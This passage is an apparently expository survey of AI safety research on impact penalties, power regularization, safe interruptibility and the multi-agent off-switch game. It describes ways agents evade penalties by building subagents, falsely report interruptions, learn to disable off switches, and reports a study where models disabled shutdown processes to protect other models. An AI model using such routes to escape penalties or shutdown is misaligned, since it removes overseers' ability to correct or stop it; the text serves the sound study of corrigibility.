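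The penalty could be changed to include B's abilities, but the designer would then have to define a subagent. Armstrong compares B with a boulder that A sets rolling past the red button. Neither can turn south, the boulder because of its momentum and B because of its program, so it is hard to say why only B "could" have pressed the button. Counting everyone's abilities would remove the need for a definition, but as one reader of the post pointed out, it would give A an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals.

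### Turner's and Krakovna's replies

Turner's answer was to drop the separate auxiliary goals and penalise the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. An agent wants power because power helps with that goal, and a subagent can't keep the agent's ability to achieve the goal constant while also increasing it. In the final version, the penalty for action a is

λ × max(V′(a) − V′(∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)),

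where V and Q now refer to the main goal, and V′(a) is the expected value of the state that follows a. The formula leaves out immediate reward, so the agent can earn what it likes in the present. It also ignores losses, and it divides by the cost of waiting one turn, so that the penalty doesn't fade when each step brings only a small gain.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent's best plan, worth 50, is to build a powerful helper. Waiting a turn reduces this to 49.5, so the denominator is 0.5. The next step of the plan leads to a state worth about 50.5 and waiting leads to one worth 50, so the penalty is about λ. A small job that gives some reward now and leaves the agent's prospects at 50 has no penalty. Turner also reported a test in a gridworld with an off switch. The agent disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less under the original penalty, but only when λ was 0.125 or less under the new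 one.

Armstrong found a way around this as well. Suppose A can finish B in N turns. A programs B to hold both robots back for one turn before pursuing the main goal if A finishes on time, and to start at once if A finishes a turn late. Building and pausing then lead to equally good prospects, so the numerator is zero and A can build B without penalty. After that, A does nothing, which also incurs no penalty. Turner largely agreed, but thought that the problem was how the formula measures inaction, and that earlier objections to AUP had proved fixable. He also granted that this objection had survived every other improvement, which is some evidence that it is harder to fix. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) does not claim that AUP reliably prevents power-seeking.

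Krakovna defended rollouts in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. In the version of the example discussed there, the penalty missed B because the auxiliary goal counted only presses by A itself, and because B never went near the red button. With a different set of goals, the rollouts would penalize A for whatever B went on to do. For instance, the designer could add a goal of reaching any state other than the starting state. If A does nothing, the world stays as it is, but if A builds B, the world soon changes and A incurs a penalty.

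Armstrong objected that this requires a definition of a subagent. Krakovna replied that the designer only needs to recognise the starting state, which seems right. Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. A penalty for building B deters A only if it is larger than the penalty for doing the job another way, and an intelligent B can control its effects so finely that building it may be the lowest-penalty way to do anything useful.

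Krakovna identified a way that a stepwise penalty with inaction rollouts gives an agent a reason to delegate. When a car drives along a winding road, the penalty compares every turn of the wheel with letting the car run off the road. If each comparison adds 1 point to the penalty, a road with 50 bends adds 50. An agent that instead builds another agent to drive is penalized once, at the start, and then does nothing. Krakovna regarded this as a general fault of inaction rollouts that someone still needs to fix.

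### When the second agent already exists and learns

In Armstrong's examples, A writes the response rule σ. If the second agent is a courier that learns, σ is whatever the courier has learned to do in response to A, and A can change σ by shaping the courier's learning.

This removes the penalty for building a subagent. Suppose A does the courier one favour a turn for 20 turns, and each favour raises the chance that the courier will press the blue button by five percentage points, from zero to certainty by the end. A could have trained it to press the red button instead, but that would also take 20 turns and be worth at most 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Walking to the red button is still A's best option, so V stays at 0.43 and A incurs no penalty. A courier that learned faster would be less useful for evading the penalty. If it stood next to the red button and needed only two favours, V would be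 0.9³, or about 0.73, and A's penalty would be 0.30 under the inaction baseline. A slow learner, like a disobedient subagent, helps A evade the penalty because A can't quickly redirect it.

A learner is also less reliable than a machine with a fixed program. Armstrong's constructions need B to keep V constant even in situations that never occur, and A can't program a courier with its own goals to do that. If the courier starts to block A's way to the red button, V falls, and A may be penalized for that too. So evading the penalty through an existing learner takes little effort but is imprecise, and nobody has shown how close to zero the penalty would stay in practice.

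The result for penalties on losses becomes weaker. The inequality W ≥ V still holds, but W is defined assuming that both agents try to achieve the goal. Suppose the cleaner gives the courier the only key to a storeroom, and the courier fetches things on request. Under relative reachability, the cleaner has lost almost nothing. If the courier later learns that refusing saves it trouble, the cleaner can no longer get things from the storeroom. A stepwise baseline never penalizes this loss, and an inaction baseline penalizes it only after the cleaner has given up the key. The guarantee therefore holds only if we also assume that the other agent will keep cooperating.

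### Limiting the power of teammates

The storeroom problem is one of dependence, which Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measured directly. Where AUP limits an agent's own power, their method limits the power that others have over it. They define the power of agent j over agent i in a state as

power(i, j) = Uᵢ − min Uᵢ(aⱼ), over j's possible actions aⱼ,

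where Uᵢ is i's expected return if everyone follows their usual policies, and Uᵢ(aⱼ) is its return if j takes action aⱼ once and then goes back to normal. Agent i then maximises its task return minus λ times the power that others have over it, added up over all the states it passes through.

In the smallest example, one option yields 3 but lets the other player reduce that to 0, while a defensive option always yields 2. The first option is worth 3 − 3λ and the second is worth 2, so the agent prefers the defensive option when λ is above one third. The penalty has to apply in every state, including states that normal play never reaches. If it applied only at the start, agents would fully trust a teammate after it had misbehaved, because the model allows for only one deviation.

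Li and Dennis proved that a finite game always has an equilibrium in which every agent makes this trade-off optimally. Nash's theorem doesn't directly imply this, because the payoffs depend on the policies themselves. They construct another game in which a saboteur sometimes takes over a teammate's move at random for one step, and show that good play in that game matches good play with the penalty. They prove the guarantee for several agents directly, so it doesn't rely on extending a single-agent proof.

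The experiments used a cooking game to test two training methods. One inserts random sabotage with probability λ at each step, and the other subtracts the power penalty directly. In the game, two cooks share a nearby pot, and each also has a private pot further away. If one uses the shared pot and the other a private one, they make nine soups, but the cook using the private pot walks past the shared one and could ruin a soup with the wrong ingredient. If both use private pots, they make eight. In a more dangerous version, the wrong ingredient causes an explosion that deducts 100,000 points. The table gives averages, mostly over five runs.

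| Setting | Training method | Task reward | Power over each cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, λ = 0.25 | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| | Random sabotage | 94.2 | 118 and 71 |
| | Direct penalty | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosive, λ = 0.0001 | Task reward only | 104.7 | 140,000 and 242,000 |
| | Random sabotage | 105.0 | 297,000 and 78,000 |
| | Direct penalty | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

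The direct penalty reduced the cooks' reward by about a tenth, and their power over each other by about 60% in the ordinary kitchen and more than 99.9% in the explosive one. Random sabotage failed in the explosive kitchen because it occurred at only one step in 10,000, which gave the cooks too few examples to learn from. But the direct penalty needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action.

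These results cover a teammate that takes one wrong action, but a teammate that learns can change its whole policy. Suppose the courier can lock the cleaner in by closing two bolts on consecutive turns, and its usual policy is to reopen any bolt it finds closed. One wrong action does no harm, so the courier's measured power is zero, but a courier that has learned a new policy can close both bolts. Li and Dennis list longer deviations as future work. They also tested only games in which all players have the same reward, although the theorem covers other games too.

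### When several agents want the same resources

Turner's formal notion of power is broader. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V* is the value of the best policy for a goal R, and the average is over randomly chosen goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. If an agent can choose where to stay forever, and each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, its power is 1/2 with one place to choose from, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

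Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, most goals lead an optimal agent to keep its options open. Researchers disagree about how much this result predicts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the theorem doesn't support the forecasts of catastrophe based on it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but notes that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power.

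Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended the definition to games in 2021. A player's power is the best return it could get, averaged over its possible goals, while the other players keep to their current strategies. In a game whose payoffs always add up to a constant c, the players' powers add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If both players always show heads, the player who wants a match is already winning, and the other could win by switching to tails, so each has a power of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can gain by changing, and the total is 0.

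So as players improve, each loses the power to profit from the other's mistakes. One commenter thought this obvious, but Turner had at first expected total power to stay constant. The definition doesn't cover the advantage of committing first, as when a driver in Chicken throws away the steering wheel. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* proposes a companion measure of how much one player affects a chosen outcome.

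Most games lie between pure conflict and shared goals. One way to place a game on this scale is to take the best total return the players could reach together and subtract the sum of their individual best returns. The result is 0 when all the players want the same thing, −2 for matching pennies, and 17.1 − 18 = −0.9 for the cleaner and the courier with one passage. Nobody has proved a general link between this number and how scarce power is.

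Experiments suggest that agents can compete for power even when their goals are unrelated. In one set, a simulated human learned to move around a three-by-three grid, and a simulated AI then learned its best responses while the human's policy stayed fixed. Each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions. Agents with the same goals valued the same positions, but when their goals were independent, the correlation between the power each had in a given position was about −0.5, although neither could physically block the other. This correlation rose to zero only when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. The 0.2 figure depends on how the researchers mixed the same-goal and independent-goal cases, and a human who kept learning might do better.

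Helping one person can also take power from another. Yang and colleagues proved a condition under which an assistant must do so. Suppose that, compared with a reference assistant, it takes ten more actions that each help its user and reduce a bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. If its other actions restore at most 1 bit, the bystander loses at least 1 bit overall. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it applies even if the assistant intends no harm. In their tests, a more capable assistant didn't always do more damage.

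If power is relative, an agent can lose it by doing nothing. Suppose ten shelves are free, and the cleaner and the courier can each claim one a day. If both do so, they get five each. If the cleaner does nothing, the courier takes all ten, and the cleaner's attainable storage falls from five shelves to none. Under the inaction baseline, a cleaner that claims its five shelves has gained power, so AUP penalises it. A baseline that assumes equal shares would avoid this penalty, but someone would have to decide what each agent is entitled to.

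Inaction can also reduce other agents' power. A cleaner that stops in the middle of the passage forces the courier to go round, which lowers the courier's return from 9 to 8.1 on every trip. The cleaner is doing nothing, so its stepwise penalty is zero for as long as it stands there.

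## Checking that interruptions do not change what agents learn

If a supervisor has to move a cleaner that is blocking the passage, the cleaner may learn to avoid the supervisor. Safe interruptibility is meant to prevent this.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The interruptions changed the task the robot experienced, even though its reward function was correct.

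### One learner

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, so that the rules of the environment stay the same. An interruption scheme (I, θ, π_INT) has three parts:

- I(s), between 0 and 1, indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed a button.
- θₜ is the probability that the agent obeys at step t.
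- π_INT is the policy it follows when it obeys, such as standing still.

An agent with the base policy π then chooses action a with probability

θₜI(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θₜI(s)) π(a | s).

If the agent always obeyed interruptions, it might never try some actions, so θₜ starts below 1 and rises towards it. A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, there is such a sequence θₜ for which, in the limit of long training, the base policy would do as well as the best possible policy from then on if the interruptions stopped.

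One of their examples shows what the definition excludes. An agent with γ = 0.5 can stay in a safe state and earn 0.9 per step, or take action a, earn 1 and move to a second state. There, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take action b, which earns nothing. Without interruptions, always choosing a gives a return of 2, and staying in the safe state gives 1.8. If θ is at least 0.5, always choosing a gives at most 1.75, so an agent that maximises its actual return stays in the safe state, where nobody can interrupt it.

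Q-learning avoids this because of the "max" in its update. Suppose the agent values a at 2 and b at 1 in the second state. After it moves there, Q-learning updates its estimate for the move towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, whichever action comes next. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the action the agent takes next. With θ at 0.5, and ignoring exploration, its target averages 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.75, so the interruption lowers the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough, and that standard Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update draws the next action from the base policy instead of using the forced one.

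They also constructed a safely interruptible version of an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment. This is some evidence that a sufficiently capable learner need not resist interruption, although no computer could run that agent.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that a version of Sarsa can ignore interruptions while staying on-policy, so off-policy learning is not the deciding factor. Researchers had initially attributed the difference between Q-learning and ordinary Sarsa, which is also on-policy, to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning that it learns about one policy while following another. In a gridworld with an off switch, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies with high total reward, learned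 to disable it.

A drawback of this indifference is that the agent also ignores harmful changes to its actions, unless the designer records those changes as part of the environment. In another gridworld, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves unreliable. Agents trained with the two methods that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while agents trained with the two that disabled the switch avoided it.

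### Why the definition fails with several learners

The 2016 definition compares the agent with an optimal policy, which may not exist when other agents are also learning. Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. A's best choice then depends on what B chooses. Comparing A with a Nash equilibrium instead is also difficult, because this game has several and learning agents may not reach any of them.

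The single-agent theorem still applies if the other agents have fixed policies and nobody interrupts them. But once a supervisor starts interrupting a courier with a fixed policy, the courier's behaviour changes as θ rises, which makes it a drifting agent. The cleaner then adapts to the interrupted courier, even if nobody ever interrupts the cleaner.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how interrupting one agent can change what another learns. Two self-driving cars are on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind, which can't overtake. Both cars learn to drive fast, and they get a small penalty for following too closely. Adam often takes over to brake, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, because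 this stops Adam from slowing it down. When it later snows and Adam needs to brake, he is afraid to because Bob's car is too close.

Suppose each car earns a reward of 1 per step at full speed and 0 while Adam brakes, and Bob's car loses 0.2 per step for following closely. If Adam brakes half the time when Bob's car keeps its distance and never when it follows closely, Bob's car earns an average of 0.5 per step by keeping its distance and 0.8 by following closely. Without the braking, it would earn 1 by keeping its distance and 0.8 by following closely, so it would keep its distance.

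Using ordinary Q-learning in both cars doesn't prevent this. The update for Bob's car takes the "max" over only that car's own actions, so it treats Adam's braking as part of the environment. Adam still has full control of his brakes but can no longer use them in practice.

### Dynamic safe interruptibility

El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the comparison with an optimal policy by a requirement on each step of learning. A group of agents has dynamic safe interruptibility if two conditions hold for every I and every π_INT:

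1. There is a sequence θₜ that rises to 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given all the agents' current Q-values, the state and the action, the probability distribution of each agent's next Q-values does not depend on θ.

The second condition allows interruptions to affect which situations the agents meet, but not what the agents learn from a given action in a given situation.

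The first condition has a drawback, because agents disobey more often when θ is lower. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the condition holds if agents explore at random with probability ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, θ is about 0.93 after a million steps, so each agent ignores about 7% of interruptions. With c′ = 0.01, each ignores only 0.07%, but exploration becomes extremely slow. If c = 1 and a supervisor tries to interrupt two agents at every step, both explore freely at the same time about once in 36,000 steps with c′ = 1 and once in 360 million with c′ = 0.01. They note that this is a worst case and that faster schedules may be enough in practice.

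Their other schedule appears to be a mistake. It uses the m-th root of the number of visits to a state, where m is the number of agents. With one agent, the chance of a free random action after n visits shrinks like 1/n², which is too fast to guarantee infinitely many such actions. Taking the 2m-th root would correct this, and for one agent it gives the square root that Orseau and Armstrong used.

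Whether the second condition holds depends on what the agents observe. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), Claus and Boutilier distinguished learners that ignore other agents from learners that estimate the value of joint actions (combinations of every agent's actions). El Mhamdi and colleagues call the first kind independent learners and the second joint action learners.

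In the matching game, a joint action learner keeps four estimates, one for each combination of actions. The combination (a₀, b₀) earns 1 whether the agents chose it freely or a supervisor forced it. Interruptions therefore affect how often each estimate changes, but not the value it approaches. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that joint action learners satisfy the definition if they explore enough and have a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if the update does not depend on θ and the experience it uses does not depend on θ once the state, the joint action and the Q-values are known. Q-learning is neutral, but standard Sarsa is not, because its experience includes a next action that may be forced.

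Joint action learners must see everyone's actions, and their tables grow quickly as agents are added. With ten agents and five actions each, a joint action learner needs 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, estimates for each state, while an independent learner needs five.

### Agents that see only their own actions

Independent learners break the guarantee even in the matching game. Suppose B currently prefers b₁ and a supervisor tries to interrupt both agents at every step, forcing A to play a₀ and B to play b₁. Action a₀ earns a reward only if B plays b₀. For this to happen, B has to ignore the interruption, explore, and then pick b₀ at random. The probability is

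(1 − θ) × ε × ½ = (ε/2)(1 − θ).

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.05 without interruptions and 0.005 at θ = 0.9. Agent A can't see why its reward has become rarer, so its estimate for a₀ falls. The second condition therefore fails, even though Q-learning is a neutral rule.

At that moment, A would prefer a₁ with or without interruptions, but over a longer period the interruptions can also change which actions the agents prefer. At θ = 0.9, B plays b₁ at least 90% of the time, so A learns to prefer a₁. A plays a₀ at least 90% of the time, so B learns to prefer b₀. If the interruptions then stop, A chooses a₁ and B chooses b₀. With ε still at 0.1, they match on only 9.5% of steps, compared with 90.5% for a pair that has learned to coordinate. The agents therefore have the wrong preferences when the supervisor hands back control, though they can correct them with further experience.

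### Dropping the interrupted steps

This can be fixed by telling every agent, after each step, whether any agent obeyed an interruption during it. The agents then leave the interrupted steps out of their learning, which El Mhamdi and colleagues call pruning. In the matching game, both agents acted freely on all the remaining steps. When B prefers b₁, it plays b₀ on ε/2 = 5% of these steps, whatever θ is.

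Deleting data can introduce a bias of its own, as Orseau and Armstrong had warned. Suppose a fast turn earns the cleaner a reward of 1 four times out of five, but the fifth time the cleaner tips over and loses 10. The turn is worth −1.2 on average. If the supervisor presses the button whenever the cleaner tips over, and the cleaner discards those steps, it will estimate that the turn is worth 1.

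El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this problem because, in their model, whether an agent obeys an interruption is settled before it acts. Once the state and everyone's actions are known, the interruption signal carries no further information about the outcome, so pruning doesn't selectively remove good or bad outcomes. They proved that, with pruning, independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration satisfy both conditions. The proof doesn't cover a supervisor who chooses which steps to label as interrupted after seeing how they turned out.

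With pruning, Bob's car discards the steps on which Adam brakes. It then estimates that keeping its distance is worth 1 per step and following closely is worth 0.8, so it keeps its distance. But the discarded steps also contain information about how to react when the car in front brakes. Bob's car would have to learn this from the times when Adam's car brakes on its own.

Pruning also wastes data. If a supervisor interrupts each of ten agents independently on 10% of steps, only about 35% of steps remain. In the matching game at θ = 0.9, only 1% remain.

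The repair for independent learners also requires the signal to be truthful. This is easy to arrange when one firm runs all the agents, but Bob's car may depend on a signal from another manufacturer's car. An agent that shapes other learners could falsely report an interruption whenever it harms them, and they would then discard the evidence of the harm.

### What the theorem leaves out

Dynamic safe interruptibility doesn't guarantee that agents will end up where they would have without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions can favour one equilibrium over another by making agents learn more about some actions and states than others. Suppose two joint action learners start the matching game with all estimates at zero and a step size of 0.1, and a supervisor forces both to choose 1 for the first 20 steps. Their estimate for (a₁, b₁) is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about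 0.88, while the one for (a₀, b₀) is still zero. When the interruptions stop, they will probably continue to choose 1.

This does no harm in the matching game, where both equilibria give the same reward. But in the office, the equilibrium determines which robot gets the passage, which is worth 0.9 per trip. A supervisor who often stops the courier there could give the cleaner a lasting advantage without violating either condition.

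The theorem for joint action learners also covers only the values they learn, not how they use those values to choose actions. In the matching game, (a₀, b₀) and (a₁, b₁) are both worth 1, so A has to predict what B will do. If it predicts from B's past actions, most of which were forced, it will expect b₁ and choose a₁. B will expect a₀ and choose b₀. They then fail to match, as the independent learners did, although all their Q-values are correct. Joint values are commonly combined with predictions of this kind. Claus and Boutilier's joint action learners, for example, also tried to learn their counterparts' strategies.

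El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest extending the second condition to everything an agent's choices depend on, including its predictions. A simple predictor could meet the extended condition by ignoring forced actions. It is less clear how an agent that deliberately shapes others could meet it, since interrupting a rival affects what that rival learns next.

The first condition depends on every agent exploring. If B never plays b₀, A will never learn what (a₀, b₀) is worth, however much A explores. The second condition is more robust because, for a joint action learner, it holds whatever policies the other agents follow, provided that the state and the joint action determine the probabilities of what happens next. But it does not determine which situations a shaping agent will steer the learner into.

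### Neural networks and language models

All these proofs are for lookup tables, in which changing one estimate does not change the others. In a neural network, an update for one situation also changes the estimates for others. El Mhamdi and colleagues suspected that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push agents into. They suggested training it more often on experience from long after the last interruption, but left this to future work.

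Research on neural networks has mostly involved a single learner. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two networks in a corridor where an interruption stopped the agent half the time, unless it first took a detour to a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not. But Leike and colleagues first had to change the code so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption forced, not the one it had proposed. They also turned off a standard feature that updates estimates over several steps at once, because it made the method partly on-policy. The guarantee can therefore depend on details that programmers normally choose for speed.

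*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated drone whose network remembers earlier observations. A supervisor sometimes took over the steering for up to two seconds. During training, the part of the network that chooses actions did not learn from the value of its proposals on the steps when the supervisor was steering, which is similar to pruning. The part that estimates values still learned from those steps.

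Even so, in 15% of the paired tests, a drone with a standard network collided after regaining control but did not collide on the same flight without an interruption. This rate fell to 4–6% with networks that received a signal about the interruption and processed it separately. Clearing the network's memory after each interruption made collisions more common, because the drone also lost useful information about nearby traffic. These results suggest that removing interrupted steps from part of the training is not enough for an agent with memory, since the interruption still affects what it remembers. The other aircraft followed scripted rules, so the study does not show how several learners would affect one another.

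No published work seems to test dynamic safe interruptibility with several neural networks, or to train language-model agents with and without interruptions and compare what they learn. Recent work on language models mostly uses "interruptible" in other senses. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) examines how models cope with interruptions and new information while they work on a problem, and *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web-browsing agents whose instructions change partway through a task. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, and that the agent can't tamper with the mechanisms for doing so.

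*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that, in groups of agents, whoever stops one agent must also be able to find and stop the work it has delegated to others. This matters for pruning too, because if a supervisor stops an agent but its helpers carry on, other agents need to know which of the helpers' later actions resulted from the interruption.

The theorems would be hard to apply to language models. Developers often train these models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can be made safely interruptible. A model may also resist a shutdown for reasons other than past interruptions. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all the models tested sometimes acted to protect another model, for example by disabling a shutdown process, although nobody had told them to. They also protected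 themselves more when another model was present. The models only received information about past interactions with the other model, so the experiments don't show what training with interruptions would do.

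## Checking that several agents still defer to a human

Safe interruptibility concerns what agents learn from interruptions. A separate problem is that an agent that understands its off switch may disable it before anyone can use it. The best-known model of whether an agent will do this is the off-switch game, in which the agent leaves the switch alone because it expects the human to use it well.

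### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can carry out its plan at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot has the same payoff as the human, but it doesn't know U, the plan's value to the human. Switching off is worth 0.

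Suppose the cleaner is thinking of throwing away a stack of papers. There is an 80% chance that they are rubbish, which makes throwing them away worth 10, and a 20% chance that they are records, which makes it worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the cleaner waits, a rational human approves only if the papers are rubbish, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

To prove this in general, let G be the expected gain from the good cases (8 here) and L the expected loss from the bad ones (4 here). Acting is worth G − L, waiting is worth G, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth L more than acting and G more than switching off, so it is never worse than either, and it is strictly better than both whenever the plan could turn out well or badly.

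The result depends on the human basing the decision on U. If the cleaner thought that approval came 80% of the time regardless of what the papers were, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is less than acting. A cleaner that treats the human as a random part of the environment therefore has no reason to wait.

People make mistakes, so a robot should not always defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In their model of human error, the human approves a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 1, the human approves a plan worth 1 about 73% of the time and a plan worth −1 about 27%.

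If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved this threshold in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. When μ is positive, the alternative to waiting is acting, so waiting loses U when the human wrongly blocks a good plan and saves |U| when the human blocks a bad one. These losses and savings cancel exactly when μ = σ²/(2β). When μ is negative, the alternative is switching off, and the calculation is symmetric. With σ and β both equal to 1, the threshold is 0.5.

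### Several agents under one human

In the multi-agent version, each agent has its own plan and the same three options. The agents choose simultaneously, and the human then decides about those that waited. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be.

With two agents, let u₁ be the payoff if only agent 1's plan goes ahead, u₂ the payoff if only agent 2's does, and f(u₁, u₂) the payoff if both do. Agrawal and colleagues call f the composition function. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is off, a case that reduces to the single-agent game. The group is corrigible if mutual waiting is a Nash equilibrium and no agent prefers acting or switching off to waiting in any equilibrium without randomisation.

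If f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is. When the human decides about agent 1, agent 2's plan adds the same amount to the payoff whether or not agent 1 goes ahead, so it doesn't affect the decision. Agent 2 therefore adds the same expected payoff to all three of agent 1's options and can't change how agent 1 ranks them. The proof holds for any beliefs, any number of agents and any choices by the other agents. Within a single round with additive payoffs, an agent that defers when alone therefore still defers alongside all four grades of other agent.

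When they don't add, the marginal contribution principle applies. Agent 1's marginal contribution, if agent 2 acts, is

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

Agent 1 will wait in that case exactly when it would wait in a single-agent game with payoff z. If its belief about z is normally distributed, it waits when the absolute value of z's mean is at most z's variance divided by 2β. If payoffs add, z is u₁. If carrying out both plans brings an extra 0.15, z is u₁ + 0.15. An agent for which u₁ has a mean of 0.4 and the limit is 0.5 would wait in the first case, but in the second z's mean is 0.55, so it acts without asking.

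Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge". That describes the theorem fairly, since no other f they examined preserves deference for all beliefs, but it is too pessimistic about agents with some margin. For example, an agent with a mean of 0.2 would keep waiting until the extra payoff exceeded 0.3.

### Two advertising campaigns

In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, one marketing manager oversees two agents that each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so f = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign, with a mean of 0.48, and pessimistic about the other's, with a mean of −0.48. All the standard deviations and β are 1. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each agent passes the single-agent test.

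Now suppose each agent expects the other to act:

- For agent 1, z = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Its mean is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. Its variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the limit is 0.16.
- For agent 2, z = 0.6u₂ − 0.6u₁. Its mean is 0.576 and its variance is 0.72, so the limit is 0.36.

Both means are over the limit, so both agents act. The table gives the payoffs each agent expects, with agent 1's first.

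| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Mutual waiting is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. An agent that waits risks the manager running only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Both agents therefore launch their campaigns, although each expects a lower payoff than if both had waited. By the standard applied to the other guarantees, this counterexample means that deference breaks when extended from one agent to a group without further conditions.

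This failure depends largely on the disagreement between the agents. If each agent had a mean of 0.48 for both campaigns, the mean of z would be zero, and neither would act just because the other did. Some of the failures in Agrawal and colleagues' other cases are less worrying than this one. Their definition counts a group as incorrigible if an agent prefers to switch itself off, which may be a nuisance but doesn't take control away from the human.

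Agrawal and colleagues show that if the agents know all the payoffs and the human never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good as any other option, whatever f is. This holds even if the agents don't know the payoffs, because a human who always picks the best available outcome makes waiting at least as good in every possible case, and therefore on average under any beliefs. The failure comes from human error, so one way to fix this is to have a more reliable human. In the advertising example, neither agent would act merely because the other did if β were 0.41 or less. The manager would then judge a campaign worth 1 correctly at least about 92% of the time, instead of 73%.

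Another fix is to make the agents' payoffs additive. If each agent had its own budget, its mean would again be 0.48 against a limit of 0.5, and both agents would wait. This is feasible for advertising but harder for the cleaner and the courier, because they share a single passage.

### Turn-taking, learning and adversaries

The agents in this model choose once, at the same time, without communicating. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that moving in turn might help, and the table shows that this depends on which agent moves first. If agent 1 moved first and agent 2 could see its choice, agent 1 would wait, because agent 2 would then wait as well (0.40 against 0.39). If agent 2 moved first, both would still act.

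The analysis also treats beliefs as fixed, which matters more for learning agents. The limit is proportional to the variance, so an agent becomes less willing to wait as it becomes more certain. Suppose an agent with a mean of 0.48 sees evidence that leaves the mean unchanged and halves the variance. Its limit falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and it stops deferring even when it is alone. Another agent could cause this deliberately by supplying the evidence, including in the additive case. The additive theorem therefore applies to each round separately and doesn't guarantee that agents that defer in one round will defer in later ones.

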